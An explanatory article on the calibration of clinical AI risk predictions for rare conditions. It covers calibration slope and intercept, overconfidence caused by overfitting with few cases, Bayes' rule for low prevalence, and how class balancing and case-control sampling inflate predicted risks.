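# Calibration of clinical AI predictions for rare conditions

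## What a predicted risk claims and what rarity changes

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's characteristics, such as age, laboratory results, a scan or the text of a record, to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop it. Some models are regression equations with a handful of predictors and others are large neural networks, but they all output a probability, such as 20%. Because a single patient either has the condition or does not, researchers can check that probability only against a group. Among all patients given a risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the condition. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies in this way.

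Rare conditions make calibration both more important and harder to achieve. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) uses the term event fraction for the share of patients in a dataset who have the condition or outcome. In a whole population, the same quantity is called the prevalence (existing cases) or the incidence (new cases over a period). The paper points out that at an event fraction of 1%, a rule that calls everyone low risk is right 99% of the time. Because that rule misses every case, accuracy is close to useless here, and a model's usefulness depends on its predicted probabilities. But 10,000 patients then include only 100 cases from which to learn or check those probabilities, and the group with the highest predicted risks may contain only a few dozen patients.

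### Ranking patients and getting their risks right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the c-index for a yes-or-no outcome. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

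The AUROC uses only the order of the predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman with an extremely high risk of cancer would then seem not to need advanced surgery.

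Much of what follows is easier on the log-odds scale. The odds for a probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds, or logit, is their natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 10% is about −2.2, 1% is −4.6 and 0.1% is −6.9. Small probabilities that are close together on the ordinary scale are well separated on the log-odds scale. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor.

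The invented example below has 3,000 patients in three equal groups. All three models rank the groups correctly, so no model with the same information could rank the patients better.

| | Observed frequency | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group (1,000 patients) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Middle group (1,000 patients) | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| High-risk group (1,000 patients) | 10% | 10% | 53% | 55% |
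| AUROC | | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| O:E ratio | | 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Calibration intercept | | 0 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Calibration slope | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The O:E ratio divides the number of observed events by the number the model expected, which is the sum of its predicted risks. A ratio below 1 means the model overpredicts. The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale. It is negative when predicted risks are too high on average and positive when they are too low. The calibration slope measures spread. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. Van Calster and colleagues call these two dimensions "height" and "width".

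Models B and C show why a reader needs the calibration slope as well as the intercept. Model B multiplies everyone's true odds by ten, so subtracting a constant from its logits would correct it completely. Model C is right for the middle group, but its predictions are too low for the low-risk group and too high for the high-risk group, so the spread of its logits needs to be halved. Only the slope distinguishes the two models. Their intercepts agree to one decimal place and their O:E ratios are nearly equal, because the high-risk group supplies most of the expected events in both.

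In a validation on 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Its predicted risks were too low on average (O:E ratio 1.23, intercept 0.81) but had roughly the right spread (slope 0.93). Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease whose predictions for 4,888 patients in Innsbruck were both too high on average (intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63). Software such as the R package CalibrationCurves estimates the intercept and slope by regressing outcomes on the logits of the predictions, but the estimates can be very imprecise when there are few events.

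### Four levels of calibration

Some definitions of "calibrated" are more demanding than others. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues sorted these definitions into four levels, each of which includes the ones below it.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the event fraction. A model that predicts the event fraction as the risk for every patient meets this requirement, but it can't distinguish patients at higher risk from those at lower risk.

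Weak calibration requires a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Standard logistic regression always meets this requirement on the data used to fit it, so the check is informative only on other data. The check is also coarse, because the intercept and slope describe only a straight line on the log-odds scale. A model can overestimate risk in one range and underestimate it in another and still have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

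Moderate calibration is the everyday definition of calibration. It means that 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the condition, and likewise for every other predicted risk. Researchers usually check it by plotting observed frequency against predicted risk. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the plot as one number, the average gap between observed frequency and predicted risk across bins of patients, but it doesn't show where the gap lies.

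Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be correct for every combination of predictor values. Van Calster and colleagues regard this as utopian. The model would need the correct mathematical form, unbiased coefficients, every nonlinear effect and interaction, and predictors free of systematic measurement error. Strong calibration is also hard to check, because even four predictors with three values each make 81 combinations. At an event fraction of 1 in 1,000, a study would need 81,000 patients, spread evenly across the combinations, to expect one case in each.

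The 2016 paper therefore recommends aiming for moderate calibration, and gives a decision-theoretic reason. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk reaches some threshold t. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by t/(1−t), all divided by the number of patients. The weight follows from the threshold, because someone willing to treat at a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. The paper proves that a moderately calibrated model has an expected net benefit at least as high as treating everybody or treating nobody, which weak calibration does not guarantee.

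Moderate calibration guarantees only that predicted risks match the average risk among patients who receive the same prediction. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) notes that a moderately calibrated model can still harm subgroups that it pools. For example, the patients with a predicted risk of 10% could be half women with a true risk of 3% and half men with a true risk of 17%. If a treatment is worth giving only above a risk of 8%, treating all of these patients benefits the group as a whole but harms the women.

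Even weak calibration, the second level, is hard to reach when events are rare. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks and counted how often models came within fixed tolerances of weak calibration. With 3,000 patients for development and an event fraction of 10% or 30%, a penalized logistic regression and two of three pretrained neural networks did so in 63% to 83% of samples. At an event fraction of 3%, or about 90 events, they did so in 35% to 50%. The third network did much worse.

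### Three things called overconfidence

Overconfidence generally means that predicted probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies support. Writers use the word for three different errors, and a model can have one without the others.

For rare conditions, the error that matters most is in the high-risk tail, the small group of patients to whom a model gives its highest predicted risks. Models B and C both predict a risk above 50% for this group, but only 10% of its members have the condition.

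A model can also be overconfident that a patient does not have the disease. Model C gives the low-risk group a risk of 0.01% when the true risk is 0.1%. The gap is so small in percentage points that it would barely affect an average such as the ECE. But among a million patients given that prediction, 1,000 would have the disease, not the predicted 100. Model B overstates the risk in this group, as well as overstating high risks. A calibration slope below 1 usually indicates that a model both overstates high risks and understates low ones.

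Some models choose among many diagnoses and attach a confidence to their first choice. Such a model is overconfident if its top diagnosis is right less often than its stated confidence implies. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) distinguishes confidence calibration, which concerns only the highest probability, whichever diagnosis it belongs to, from classwise calibration, which concerns the probabilities for each diagnosis separately.

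Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, show how confidence calibration can mislead. In their example, a model gives half its patients diagnosis 1 and the other half diagnosis 2, always with 60% confidence. Diagnosis 1 is right 20% of the time and diagnosis 2 is always right. The average accuracy is 60%, so the model passes even though its stated confidence is wrong for every patient. They propose checking confidence separately for each diagnosis, since a patient given a 60% prediction of disease D wants to know how often that prediction is right for disease D. Errors are harder to detect in the overall figure when a diagnosis is rare. If a rare diagnosis accounts for 1% of a model's first choices, with a stated confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 50%, the error shifts overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

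"Tail" is also ambiguous. In work on risk models it means the highest predicted risks for one condition, but in work on image classifiers and diagnostic systems the "long tail" means the diagnoses with few examples each. The two need not overlap, because a common disease also has a high-risk tail and a model may never give a rare diagnosis a high probability. Here "high-risk tail" means the highest predicted risks for one condition, and "rare class" means a diagnosis with few training examples.

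### Bayes' rule for a condition that affects 1 in 1,000

Suppose a condition affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has 95% sensitivity (it is positive in 95% of people who have the condition) and 95% specificity (it is negative in 95% of people who do not). If 100,000 people take the test, 95 of the 100 who have the condition test positive, and so do 4,995 (5%) of the 99,900 who do not. So 95 of the 5,090 positive results, or about 2%, are true positives. This share is the test's positive predictive value.

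The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds before the test are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of a positive result in people with the condition divided by its frequency in people without it. Here the ratio is 95%/5%, or 19, so the odds after the test are 19 to 999. On the log-odds scale, −6.9 plus 2.9 gives −4.0.

By the same rule, evidence raises the risk of a 1-in-1,000 condition to 50% only if it is 999 times as frequent in people with the condition as in people without it. If the errors of this test were independent from one use to the next, two positive results would raise the risk to only 27%, and three would raise it to 87%. Where 1 person in 10 has the condition, a single positive result raises the risk to 68%.

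A model can be well calibrated even when its positive results have a low predictive value. One that gave each of those 5,090 people a risk of 2% would be right. It would be miscalibrated if it gave them 60%, and a probability that is correct in one population can be wrong when applied to another. *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik* (Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that screens electrocardiograms recorded during normal rhythm for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Its sensitivity was 79% and its specificity 79.5%. In the study cohort, where 8.4% of patients had the arrhythmia, 26% of positive results would be true. Among 50-year-olds, with a prevalence of about 0.5%, 1.9% would be true.

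Searches for rare diseases need far better specificity than that. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* tested algorithms that look for undiagnosed patients in electronic health records. Most had a specificity above 99.995%, or fewer than 5 false alarms per 100,000 unaffected people. Even so, the highest positive predictive value was 10.67%, for the genetic disorder Williams syndrome.

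Clinicians often get this arithmetic wrong. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports a 2014 study that gave 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students nearly the same problem (a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a 5% false positive rate), and 14 answered correctly. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) tested 30 physicians and 56 students on eight such problems. Between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong, and wrong answers were often given with some confidence. Specialists and senior physicians did better than residents, but their average score, weighted for confidence, was still slightly negative. It therefore seems unwise to rely on clinicians to correct an inflated risk themselves.

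### Where the absolute number matters

If a clinic wants to give its 50 appointments to the patients at highest risk, ranking is enough. But most decisions compare a patient's risk with a threshold, so the predicted value matters too. Suppose doctors in the invented example refer everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary referrals per case found. Using model A, they refer the high-risk group, which has 100 cases among 1,000 patients. Using model B, they also refer the middle group, which adds 1,000 referrals but only 10 cases, or 99 unnecessary referrals per additional case. The two models have the same AUROC, but model B's net benefit is a fifth of model A's.

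Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using a validation study in 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham ranked patients marginally better, with an AUROC of 0.776, but overestimated their risk. At the traditional risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

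Patients also act directly on the predicted probability. The same paper gives the example of couples considering in vitro fertilization, who are given false hope during an already stressful treatment if their chance of a live birth is overestimated. With a rare disease, the error usually causes needless alarm. A patient in model C's high-risk group would be told that they more likely than not have the disease, although nine in ten patients with that prediction do not.

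## Why models fitted to few cases overstate high risks

In the invented example, model C overstated high risks and understated low ones. An ordinary fit to unaltered data can produce this pattern if the data contain few cases. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. Those coefficients reflect both real associations and chance patterns in the sample, and the effect of chance is larger when there are fewer cases.

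### How noisy coefficients widen the predictions

Suppose 10% of people without a disease have an old scar, and scars have nothing to do with the disease. Among 50 patients with the disease, about 5 should have a scar, but roughly one sample in eight will contain 8 or more. With 8, the estimated odds ratio is 1.7, so the model raises the predicted odds of disease by 70% for every new patient with a scar. With 500 cases, an equally likely excess would be 58 patients with scars instead of 50, giving an odds ratio of only 1.2. Adding more patients without the disease barely helps, because the data already show how common scars are among them.

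Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, attributes the problem to the small number of cases rather than to rarity itself. A sample of 1,000 with 20 cases is a problem, but a sample of 100,000 with 2,000 cases is not, even though cases make up 2% of both.

A model with 18 predictors has 18 coefficient errors. For each patient, the model multiplies the predictor values by the coefficients and adds up the results, so the predicted log-odds equal the true log-odds plus a weighted sum of the errors. In new patients this sum is, on average, uncorrelated with the true log-odds, so it only adds variance. If the true log-odds have a variance of 1 and the weighted sum has a variance of 0.43, the predicted log-odds have a variance of 1.43.

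Only the true part of the prediction helps predict new outcomes, so regressing those outcomes on the predicted log-odds gives a calibration slope of about 1/1.43, or 0.70. If a patient's predicted log-odds are one unit above the mean, their true log-odds are, on average, only 0.70 units above it.

Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, measured this effect in simulated data with ten predictors. They generated 1,000 datasets for each combination of sample size, event fraction and predictor strength. In the stronger setting, each yes-or-no predictor doubled or halved the odds, and in the weaker setting every coefficient was half as large. The average slopes for maximum likelihood were:

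| Patients | Event fraction | Expected cases | Slope, weaker predictors | Slope, stronger predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 25 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The calibration slope depends much more on the number of cases than on the number of patients. Models fitted to 30 cases among 3,000 patients had only slightly better slopes than models fitted to 25 cases among 500. Weaker predictors gave lower slopes because the noise was larger relative to the real differences between patients.

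Real data behave similarly. Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, drew repeated samples from 20,413 intensive-care patients, 17% of whom developed acute kidney injury. They fitted models to each sample and checked them in the full dataset. With ten predictors, the average calibration slope was 0.29 in samples of 100 patients, 0.75 in samples of 500 and 0.87 in samples of 1,000. With 20 predictors, it was 0.76 in samples of 1,000. Those samples contained about 170 cases each. For a condition affecting 1% of patients, a sample would need about 17,000 patients to include as many cases.

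### Estimating the slope from the original fit

In 1990 Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie proposed an estimate of the slope that requires no new patients:

S = (χ² − k)/χ²

Here k is the number of parameters, not counting the intercept, and χ² is the model's likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much the predictors improve the fit. It is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the fitted model and a model that gives everyone the same risk. Useless predictors also improve the fit by chance, and k of them raise χ² by about k on average. Subtracting k therefore leaves the part of the improvement that should carry over to new patients. With 18 parameters and a χ² of 60, S is (60 − 18)/60, or 0.70. The ratio of noise to signal is 18/42, or 0.43, the same as in the example above.

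The estimate is approximate. *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* notes that it should hold when the c-index is modest and the predictors are normally distributed. Pate and colleagues tested it in about 14,000 simulated scenarios. On average, it was too high when the c-index was above about 0.73 and too low below that. At c-indexes between 0.80 and 0.85, it exceeded the true slope by 0.10 on average and by almost 0.4 in the worst scenarios. A model that ranks patients well may therefore be more overfitted than S indicates. The simulated event fractions ranged from 5% to 95%, so the size of the error is uncertain for rarer conditions.

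Pate and colleagues recommend a bootstrap estimate instead. The analyst draws patients from the original data with replacement, refits the model to them and measures the new model's slope in the original data. The analyst repeats this a few hundred times and averages the slopes. The bootstrap estimate's median error across scenarios was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for S.

Neither estimate is dependable in a single small dataset. Earlier studies found that estimates of this kind tend to be highest in the samples that need the most correction. One likely reason is that chance associations inflate χ² as well as the coefficients, which raises S. More cases are a better safeguard. For a 13-predictor model of pre-eclampsia, which affected 5% of the women, Pate and colleagues calculated that an average slope of 0.9 requires about 4,000 women, or 200 cases. A model that ranked patients equally well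 for a condition affecting 1% of them would need about 20,000 patients to include that many cases.

### What a predicted 50% means when the slope is 0.70

Suppose a model has a slope of 0.70 and its predictions are correct for patients at 1% risk, whose log-odds are −4.6. For everyone else, the true log-odds are −4.6 plus 0.70 times the distance between the predicted log-odds and −4.6. A predicted 50% has log-odds of 0, which is 4.6 above that point. The true log-odds are therefore −4.6 + 3.2, or −1.4, which is a risk of 20%. The same calculation gives the other values:

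| Predicted risk | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0.2% | 1% | 1.6% | 5% | 20% | 54% |

For a prediction of 2% the error is less than half a percentage point, but for a prediction of 90% it is 36 points. Summary measures may barely reflect this error because so few patients receive high predictions. Suppose 20 of 10,000 patients get a prediction of 50% and every other prediction is correct. The model predicts 10 cases among the 20, but only 4 occur. If the whole group has 100 cases, the O:E ratio is 0.94, well within the range expected by chance, and the ECE rises by only 0.06 percentage points. Yet the model overstates risk by a factor of 2.5 for the 20 patients whom a doctor is most likely to refer or treat.

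### Why picking the highest predictions picks out errors

A model's highest predictions would be too high on average even if its errors were equally likely to go in either direction. For example, a model might make predictions for 9,000 patients with odds of 1 to 90 (a risk of 1.1%) and 100 patients with odds of 1 to 9 (10%). In each group, it predicts the right odds for 90% of patients, odds ten times too high for 5% and odds ten times too low for 5%.

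The model then predicts 10% for 90 of the truly high-risk patients and for 450 low-risk patients whose odds it overstated. About 14 of these 540 patients, or 2.6%, will have the condition. The model's 10% predictions are therefore almost four times too high, even though it is exactly right for nine patients in ten and its errors are symmetric. It also predicts 53% for five patients whose true risk is 10%.

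Rarity makes the overstatement worse. Low-risk patients are so numerous that even a small share of them, wrongly predicted to be at high risk, outnumbers the patients whose risk is actually high. Underestimating the risk of some high-risk patients can't compensate, because there are too few of them.

This is the same effect that a calibration slope below 1 describes, as it appears among high-risk patients. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, give an exact formula for it when predictors are normally distributed. Among patients with the same prediction, the true log-odds vary around an average of the predicted log-odds times a constant. The constant falls as the fitted coefficients grow too large, or as their relative sizes differ more from the true ones.

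### Overconfidence in a correctly specified model

Bai and colleagues prove that logistic regression is overconfident even when the true risks follow a logistic model exactly and patients far outnumber parameters.

The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed predictors and a fit without any penalty on large coefficients. The number of parameters d and the number of patients n both grow without limit, while their ratio d/n settles at a small constant. Under these conditions, for every predicted probability p between 50% and 100%, the observed frequency is lower than p. When d/n is small, the gap is approximately

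C × d/n

where C is a positive number that depends on p and on the strength of the true effects. Doubling the number of patients roughly halves the gap without removing it. In simulations with 100 predictors and between 400 and 10,000 patients, the model was overconfident at every sample size, and the gaps closely matched the theory.

Classical statistical theory assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the number of patients grows, and it predicts that errors are about equally likely in either direction. The consistent overconfidence appears only when the number of parameters grows too, which Bai and colleagues consider more realistic. The overconfidence also depends on the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. Bai and colleagues constructed a different curve that makes the fitted model slightly underconfident, but only for predictions between 50% and 51%.

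The theorem covers only an expected event fraction of exactly 50%, because its model has no intercept and its predictors are symmetric around zero. In that setting, predictions are too high above 50% and too low below it. When the event fraction is 1%, an overfitted model's predictions usually change from too low to too high somewhere near 1%, so a prediction of 10% is likely to be too high. The evidence that overfitting produces the same kind of error for rare outcomes comes from simulations by Puhr and colleagues, which also suggest using the number of parameters per case instead of d/n.

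### Separation, and networks that have fitted their training data

When there are very few cases, a predictor can divide them perfectly from the other patients by chance, which statisticians call separation. For example, a dataset might record 40 unrelated yes-or-no findings, each present in half the population and none connected with the disease. With five cases, the chance that at least one finding is present in all five or absent in all five is 92%. With 20 cases, it is below 1 in 10,000.

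If all five cases in the data have a particular finding, maximum likelihood has no finite estimate for that finding's coefficient, because the fit keeps improving as the model lowers the risk of patients without the finding toward zero. Software usually stops at some very large value. This problem, called separation, can also produce extremely high predicted risks. If the only three carriers of a gene variant in the data all have the disease, the predicted risk for the next carrier approaches 100%. If some combination of predictors separates every case from every other patient, all predictions move toward 0% or 100%.

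Separation is uncommon in small regressions with a few dozen cases. Puhr and colleagues used ten predictors and more than 20 expected cases in every scenario, and found separation in at most 4 of the 1,000 datasets per scenario. Separation is common when a model has thousands of inputs, which is one reason neural networks become overconfident.

A neural network learns by reducing a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. This loss stays above zero even after the network classifies every training patient correctly. A patient with the disease and a predicted risk of 90% still contributes 0.105. Doubling all the log-odds would raise that prediction to 98.8% and cut the patient's loss to 0.012, without changing how the network classifies anyone. Further training therefore keeps enlarging the log-odds. The network then gives new patients equally extreme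 probabilities, although it misclassifies some of them. Bai and colleagues cite an image classifier whose average confidence was 87% and whose accuracy was 72%.

This process affects rare classes more. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, analysed linear classifiers, including the final layer of a pretrained network when developers retrain only that layer. When the training data are separable, the fit uses chance features of individual patients to move some who would otherwise fall near or beyond the decision boundary to a fixed distance on the correct side. The model's capacity to do this is limited, but moving the members of a small class uses little of it. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, 4,000 features and a 15% minority class, the fit moved more than half of that class this way. The classifier therefore classifies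 its training cases perfectly but misses many new ones.

Lyu and colleagues also found, in simulations with 1,000 observations and 500 features, that predicted probabilities became more inflated as the minority class became rarer. But they had first shifted the decision boundary to equalize the two classes' error rates. That shift alone raises the predicted risk of the rare class, much as resampling does, so at least some of the inflation comes from the shift rather than overfitting.

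### Which predictions are unreliable

Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, compared each predicted risk with a second estimate from the same training data to find individual predictions that the data could not support.

To build the second estimate, they modeled the patients with the outcome with one multivariate normal distribution and the patients without it with another. They drew at least a million artificial patients from each distribution and ran them through the risk model to find how often each score occurs with and without the outcome. They then used Bayes' rule to combine the ratio of those frequencies with the event fraction. The unreliability score is the absolute difference between the resulting probability and the model's prediction.

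At an event fraction of 50%, the average score was only slightly higher for predictions near 0% or 100% than for those near 50%. At 1%, unreliable predictions were concentrated among high predicted risks. Myers and colleagues attribute this to the model having few cases from which to learn what high risk looks like. The result comes from a calculation that assumes a uniform spread of likelihood ratios and uses no patient data. It also follows largely from Bayes' rule. At an event fraction of 1%, the rule keeps most of the second estimates low, so they usually disagree with a high prediction.

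The test on patients used GRACE, a score that predicts death within six months of a heart attack or unstable angina. Of 43,063 patients, 7.15% died. High predicted risks again tended to have high unreliability scores. GRACE overestimated the risk of death in the half of patients with higher unreliability scores and was well calibrated in the other half. But it underestimated the risk in the 1% with the highest unreliability scores. The same happened with a model for stroke in hospital, which only 85 of 16,618 patients had. That model's highest predictions were about 3%, so it provides little evidence about patients with high predicted risks.

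The study therefore gives reason to doubt high predictions of rare outcomes, but it doesn't show that they are always too high. GRACE was well calibrated overall, and its errors may have had causes other than overfitting.

### When maximum likelihood underestimates rare events

There is also a well-known argument that logistic regression underestimates the probabilities of rare events. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) develops it for political science, where rare events include wars, and identifies two sources of error.

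The first is bias in the coefficients. Suppose a single predictor tends to be higher in cases than in other patients. A handful of cases will rarely include the unusual ones with low values, so the fit underestimates how far the cases extend into the range of ordinary patients. It then gives those patients too little risk. For a simplified model in which only the intercept is estimated, King and Zeng derive an approximate bias of

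(π − 0.5)/(nπ(1 − π))

in log-odds, where π is the average risk and n the number of patients. When events are rare, this is about −1 divided by twice the number of cases. With 5 cases, the bias is −0.1, and a true risk of 1% becomes about 0.9%. With 30 cases, it becomes 0.98%.

The second source is that analysts treat the estimated coefficients as if they were exact. Allowing for uncertainty means averaging the predicted risk over the plausible coefficients. The S-shaped curve bends upward at low probabilities, so this averaging raises a low risk. King and Zeng approximate the change as

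(0.5 − p) × p × (1 − p) × V

where p is the predicted risk and V the variance of the patient's predicted log-odds. For a patient at 1% with a standard error of 0.5, the correction adds 0.12 percentage points. Above 50% its sign reverses, and a prediction of 90% with a standard error of 1 falls to about 86%. On predictions above 50%, then, King and Zeng agree that the usual estimates are too high.

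The disagreement about lower predictions is smaller than it looks. Maximum likelihood with an intercept makes the average predicted risk equal the event fraction in the training data, as Puhr and colleagues point out, so it can't underestimate every patient's risk in those data. In King and Zeng's own simulations, the intercept was too low, which lowered the predicted risk of the average patient, but the predictor's coefficient was too high, which offset this by raising the predicted risk of the highest-risk patients. Together, these errors spread the predictions too widely, which also produces a calibration slope below 1.

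The two arguments also concern different averages. King and Zeng average the predicted risk for a patient with given characteristics over many hypothetical repetitions of the study. The calibration slope concerns one fitted model and the patients who receive a particular prediction from it. A method can be nearly right on average for each type of patient and still produce high predictions that are too high, because patients whose risk the model overestimates are more likely to receive high predictions.

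The downward bias matters most when estimating a typical patient's risk from only a handful of cases. With 30 cases, it lowers a 1% risk by about 2% of its value, while chance variation in the number of cases can easily change the estimated event fraction by 18%. At high predicted risks, overstatement outweighs the downward bias. Puhr and colleagues found average calibration slopes of 0.85 and 0.51 with 30 cases. If models with these slopes were correct at 1%, a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to an actual risk of 33% with the first slope and 10% with the second.

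King and Zeng's preferred correction, which adds an adjustment for uncertainty to bias-corrected estimates, is a poor choice for identifying high-risk patients. When Puhr and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with an event fraction of 1% and weaker predictors, the correction made the average predicted risk 36% too high and lowered the calibration slope from 0.51 to 0.40. King and Zeng accepted some bias because the correction gave smaller squared errors in their own simulations, which had one predictor. In the simulations by Puhr and colleagues, which had ten predictors, it gave the largest squared errors in almost every setting.

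## Training on few cases: balanced samples, enriched samples and penalties

Developers who have few cases often alter the training data so that cases and non-cases count about equally. They usually complain that a model trained on the original data detects no cases. Software commonly labels a patient positive when the predicted risk is above 50%, and hardly anyone's predicted risk is that high when only 1% of patients are cases. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, the median sensitivity at this cutoff was 0%.

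Balancing the data solves the problem by inflating the predicted risks, but a lower cutoff solves it without changing them. Penalties on large coefficients are meant to reduce the overfitting caused by having few cases, although one popular penalty also inflates the predicted risks of rare events.

### Balancing and enriching a sample

Suppose a hospital has the records of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition. Random undersampling keeps the 100 cases and a random 100 of the 9,900 non-cases. Random oversampling keeps all 10,000 patients and redraws cases, with replacement, until there are 9,900 of them, so each case appears about 99 times.

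SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) adds artificial cases instead of copies. It takes a real case, finds the most similar other cases (usually five) and places new cases at random points between that case and these neighbours. A patient aged 40 with a blood glucose of 6 and a neighbour aged 50 with a blood glucose of 8 could produce an artificial patient aged 45 with a blood glucose of 7. When the data include categories or tightly linked laboratory values, SMOTE may create a patient who could not exist.

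Class weights multiply each case's contribution to the loss, here by 99, without changing the data. In an ordinary logistic regression, this gives exactly the same coefficients as including 99 copies of each case.

Case-control enrichment happens earlier, when researchers recruit participants. For a rare disease they may enrol every patient they can find, say 200, and 800 people without the disease. The model then trains on a sample in which 20% of people have the disease, even if it affects only 1 person in 1,000 in the population. Researchers often have no alternative, because a random sample of the population would need 200,000 people to include 200 cases.

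Discarding non-cases that a hospital already has is harder to defend. For a predictor with a weak effect, the variance of the coefficient is roughly proportional to 1/cases + 1/non-cases. This sum is 0.0101 for the hospital's full data and 0.02 after undersampling, so the variance almost doubles. In the earlier example of an overfitted model, doubling the noise would lower the calibration slope from 0.70 to about 0.54. With four non-cases per case, the sum is 0.0125, so a case-control study loses little precision by stopping there.

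### How balancing shifts every prediction

By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of disease are the odds in the whole group multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the patient's features. Random balancing changes the group's odds but not the likelihood ratio. If 1% of the group has the disease, its odds are 1 to 99, and 1:1 balancing raises them to 1 to 1. A model that fits the balanced data perfectly therefore gives every patient odds that are 99 times too high.

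On the log-odds scale, every prediction rises by the same amount:

shift = ln(training odds) − ln(population odds)

Here that is 0 − (−4.6), or ln 99, about 4.6. The effect on probabilities is drastic:

| Prediction after 1:1 balancing | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk at an event fraction of 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 33% | 50% | 91% |

A prediction of 50% means only that the patient's risk is average. Model B in the invented example has the same kind of error, which neither the AUROC nor the calibration slope reveals.

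Subtracting the shift reverses it:

corrected odds = model's odds × (population odds / training odds)

In the case-control study with 200 cases and 800 controls, the training odds are 0.25. If the disease affects 1 person in 1,000, the population odds are 1/999, which is about 1/250 of the training odds. After correction for this difference, a prediction of 50% becomes 0.4%, and a prediction of 90% becomes 3.5%.

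For undersampling, the ratio equals the share of non-cases the developer kept. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, write the correction as adding the logarithm of that share to the model's log-odds. In a logistic regression, this changes only the intercept.

The formula assumes that cases in the training data have the same distribution of features as cases in the population, and likewise for non-cases. Random undersampling meets this assumption by design, but a case-control study may not. If its cases come from a specialist clinic and its controls are healthy volunteers, the two groups differ more than the patients a doctor has to tell apart. The likelihood ratios are then wrong, and adjusting by a constant cannot correct them.

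Some studies also choose participants by a predictor, for instance by taking equal numbers of men and women with and without the disease. *Correcting Classifiers for Sample Selection Bias in Two-Phase Case-Control Studies* addresses such designs, where four strata are equally large in the training data but not in the population. The shift then differs between strata, so a single constant corrects some patients' predictions too much and others too little.

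A case-control study also can't provide the population's event fraction, so the developer must get it from another source. If the developer assumes that the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 but it actually affects 1 in 2,000, low corrected risks will be about twice as high as they should be. Researchers have applied the shift to real case-control data in a model for monogenic diabetes.

### Balancing in simulated patients

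Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the damage in 24 simulated scenarios, which combined event fractions of 1%, 10% and 30% with 3 to 24 predictors and training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients. The true model had a c-index of about 0.75. For each scenario, they generated 2,000 training sets, balanced them by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, fitted logistic regressions with and without a penalty, and tested the predictions on 100,000 new patients.

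Models trained on the original data had median calibration intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. After balancing, the median intercepts were −4.5 or lower at an event fraction of 1%, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The intercepts expected from Bayes' rule are −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8, so the change in event fraction accounts for nearly all of the overprediction.

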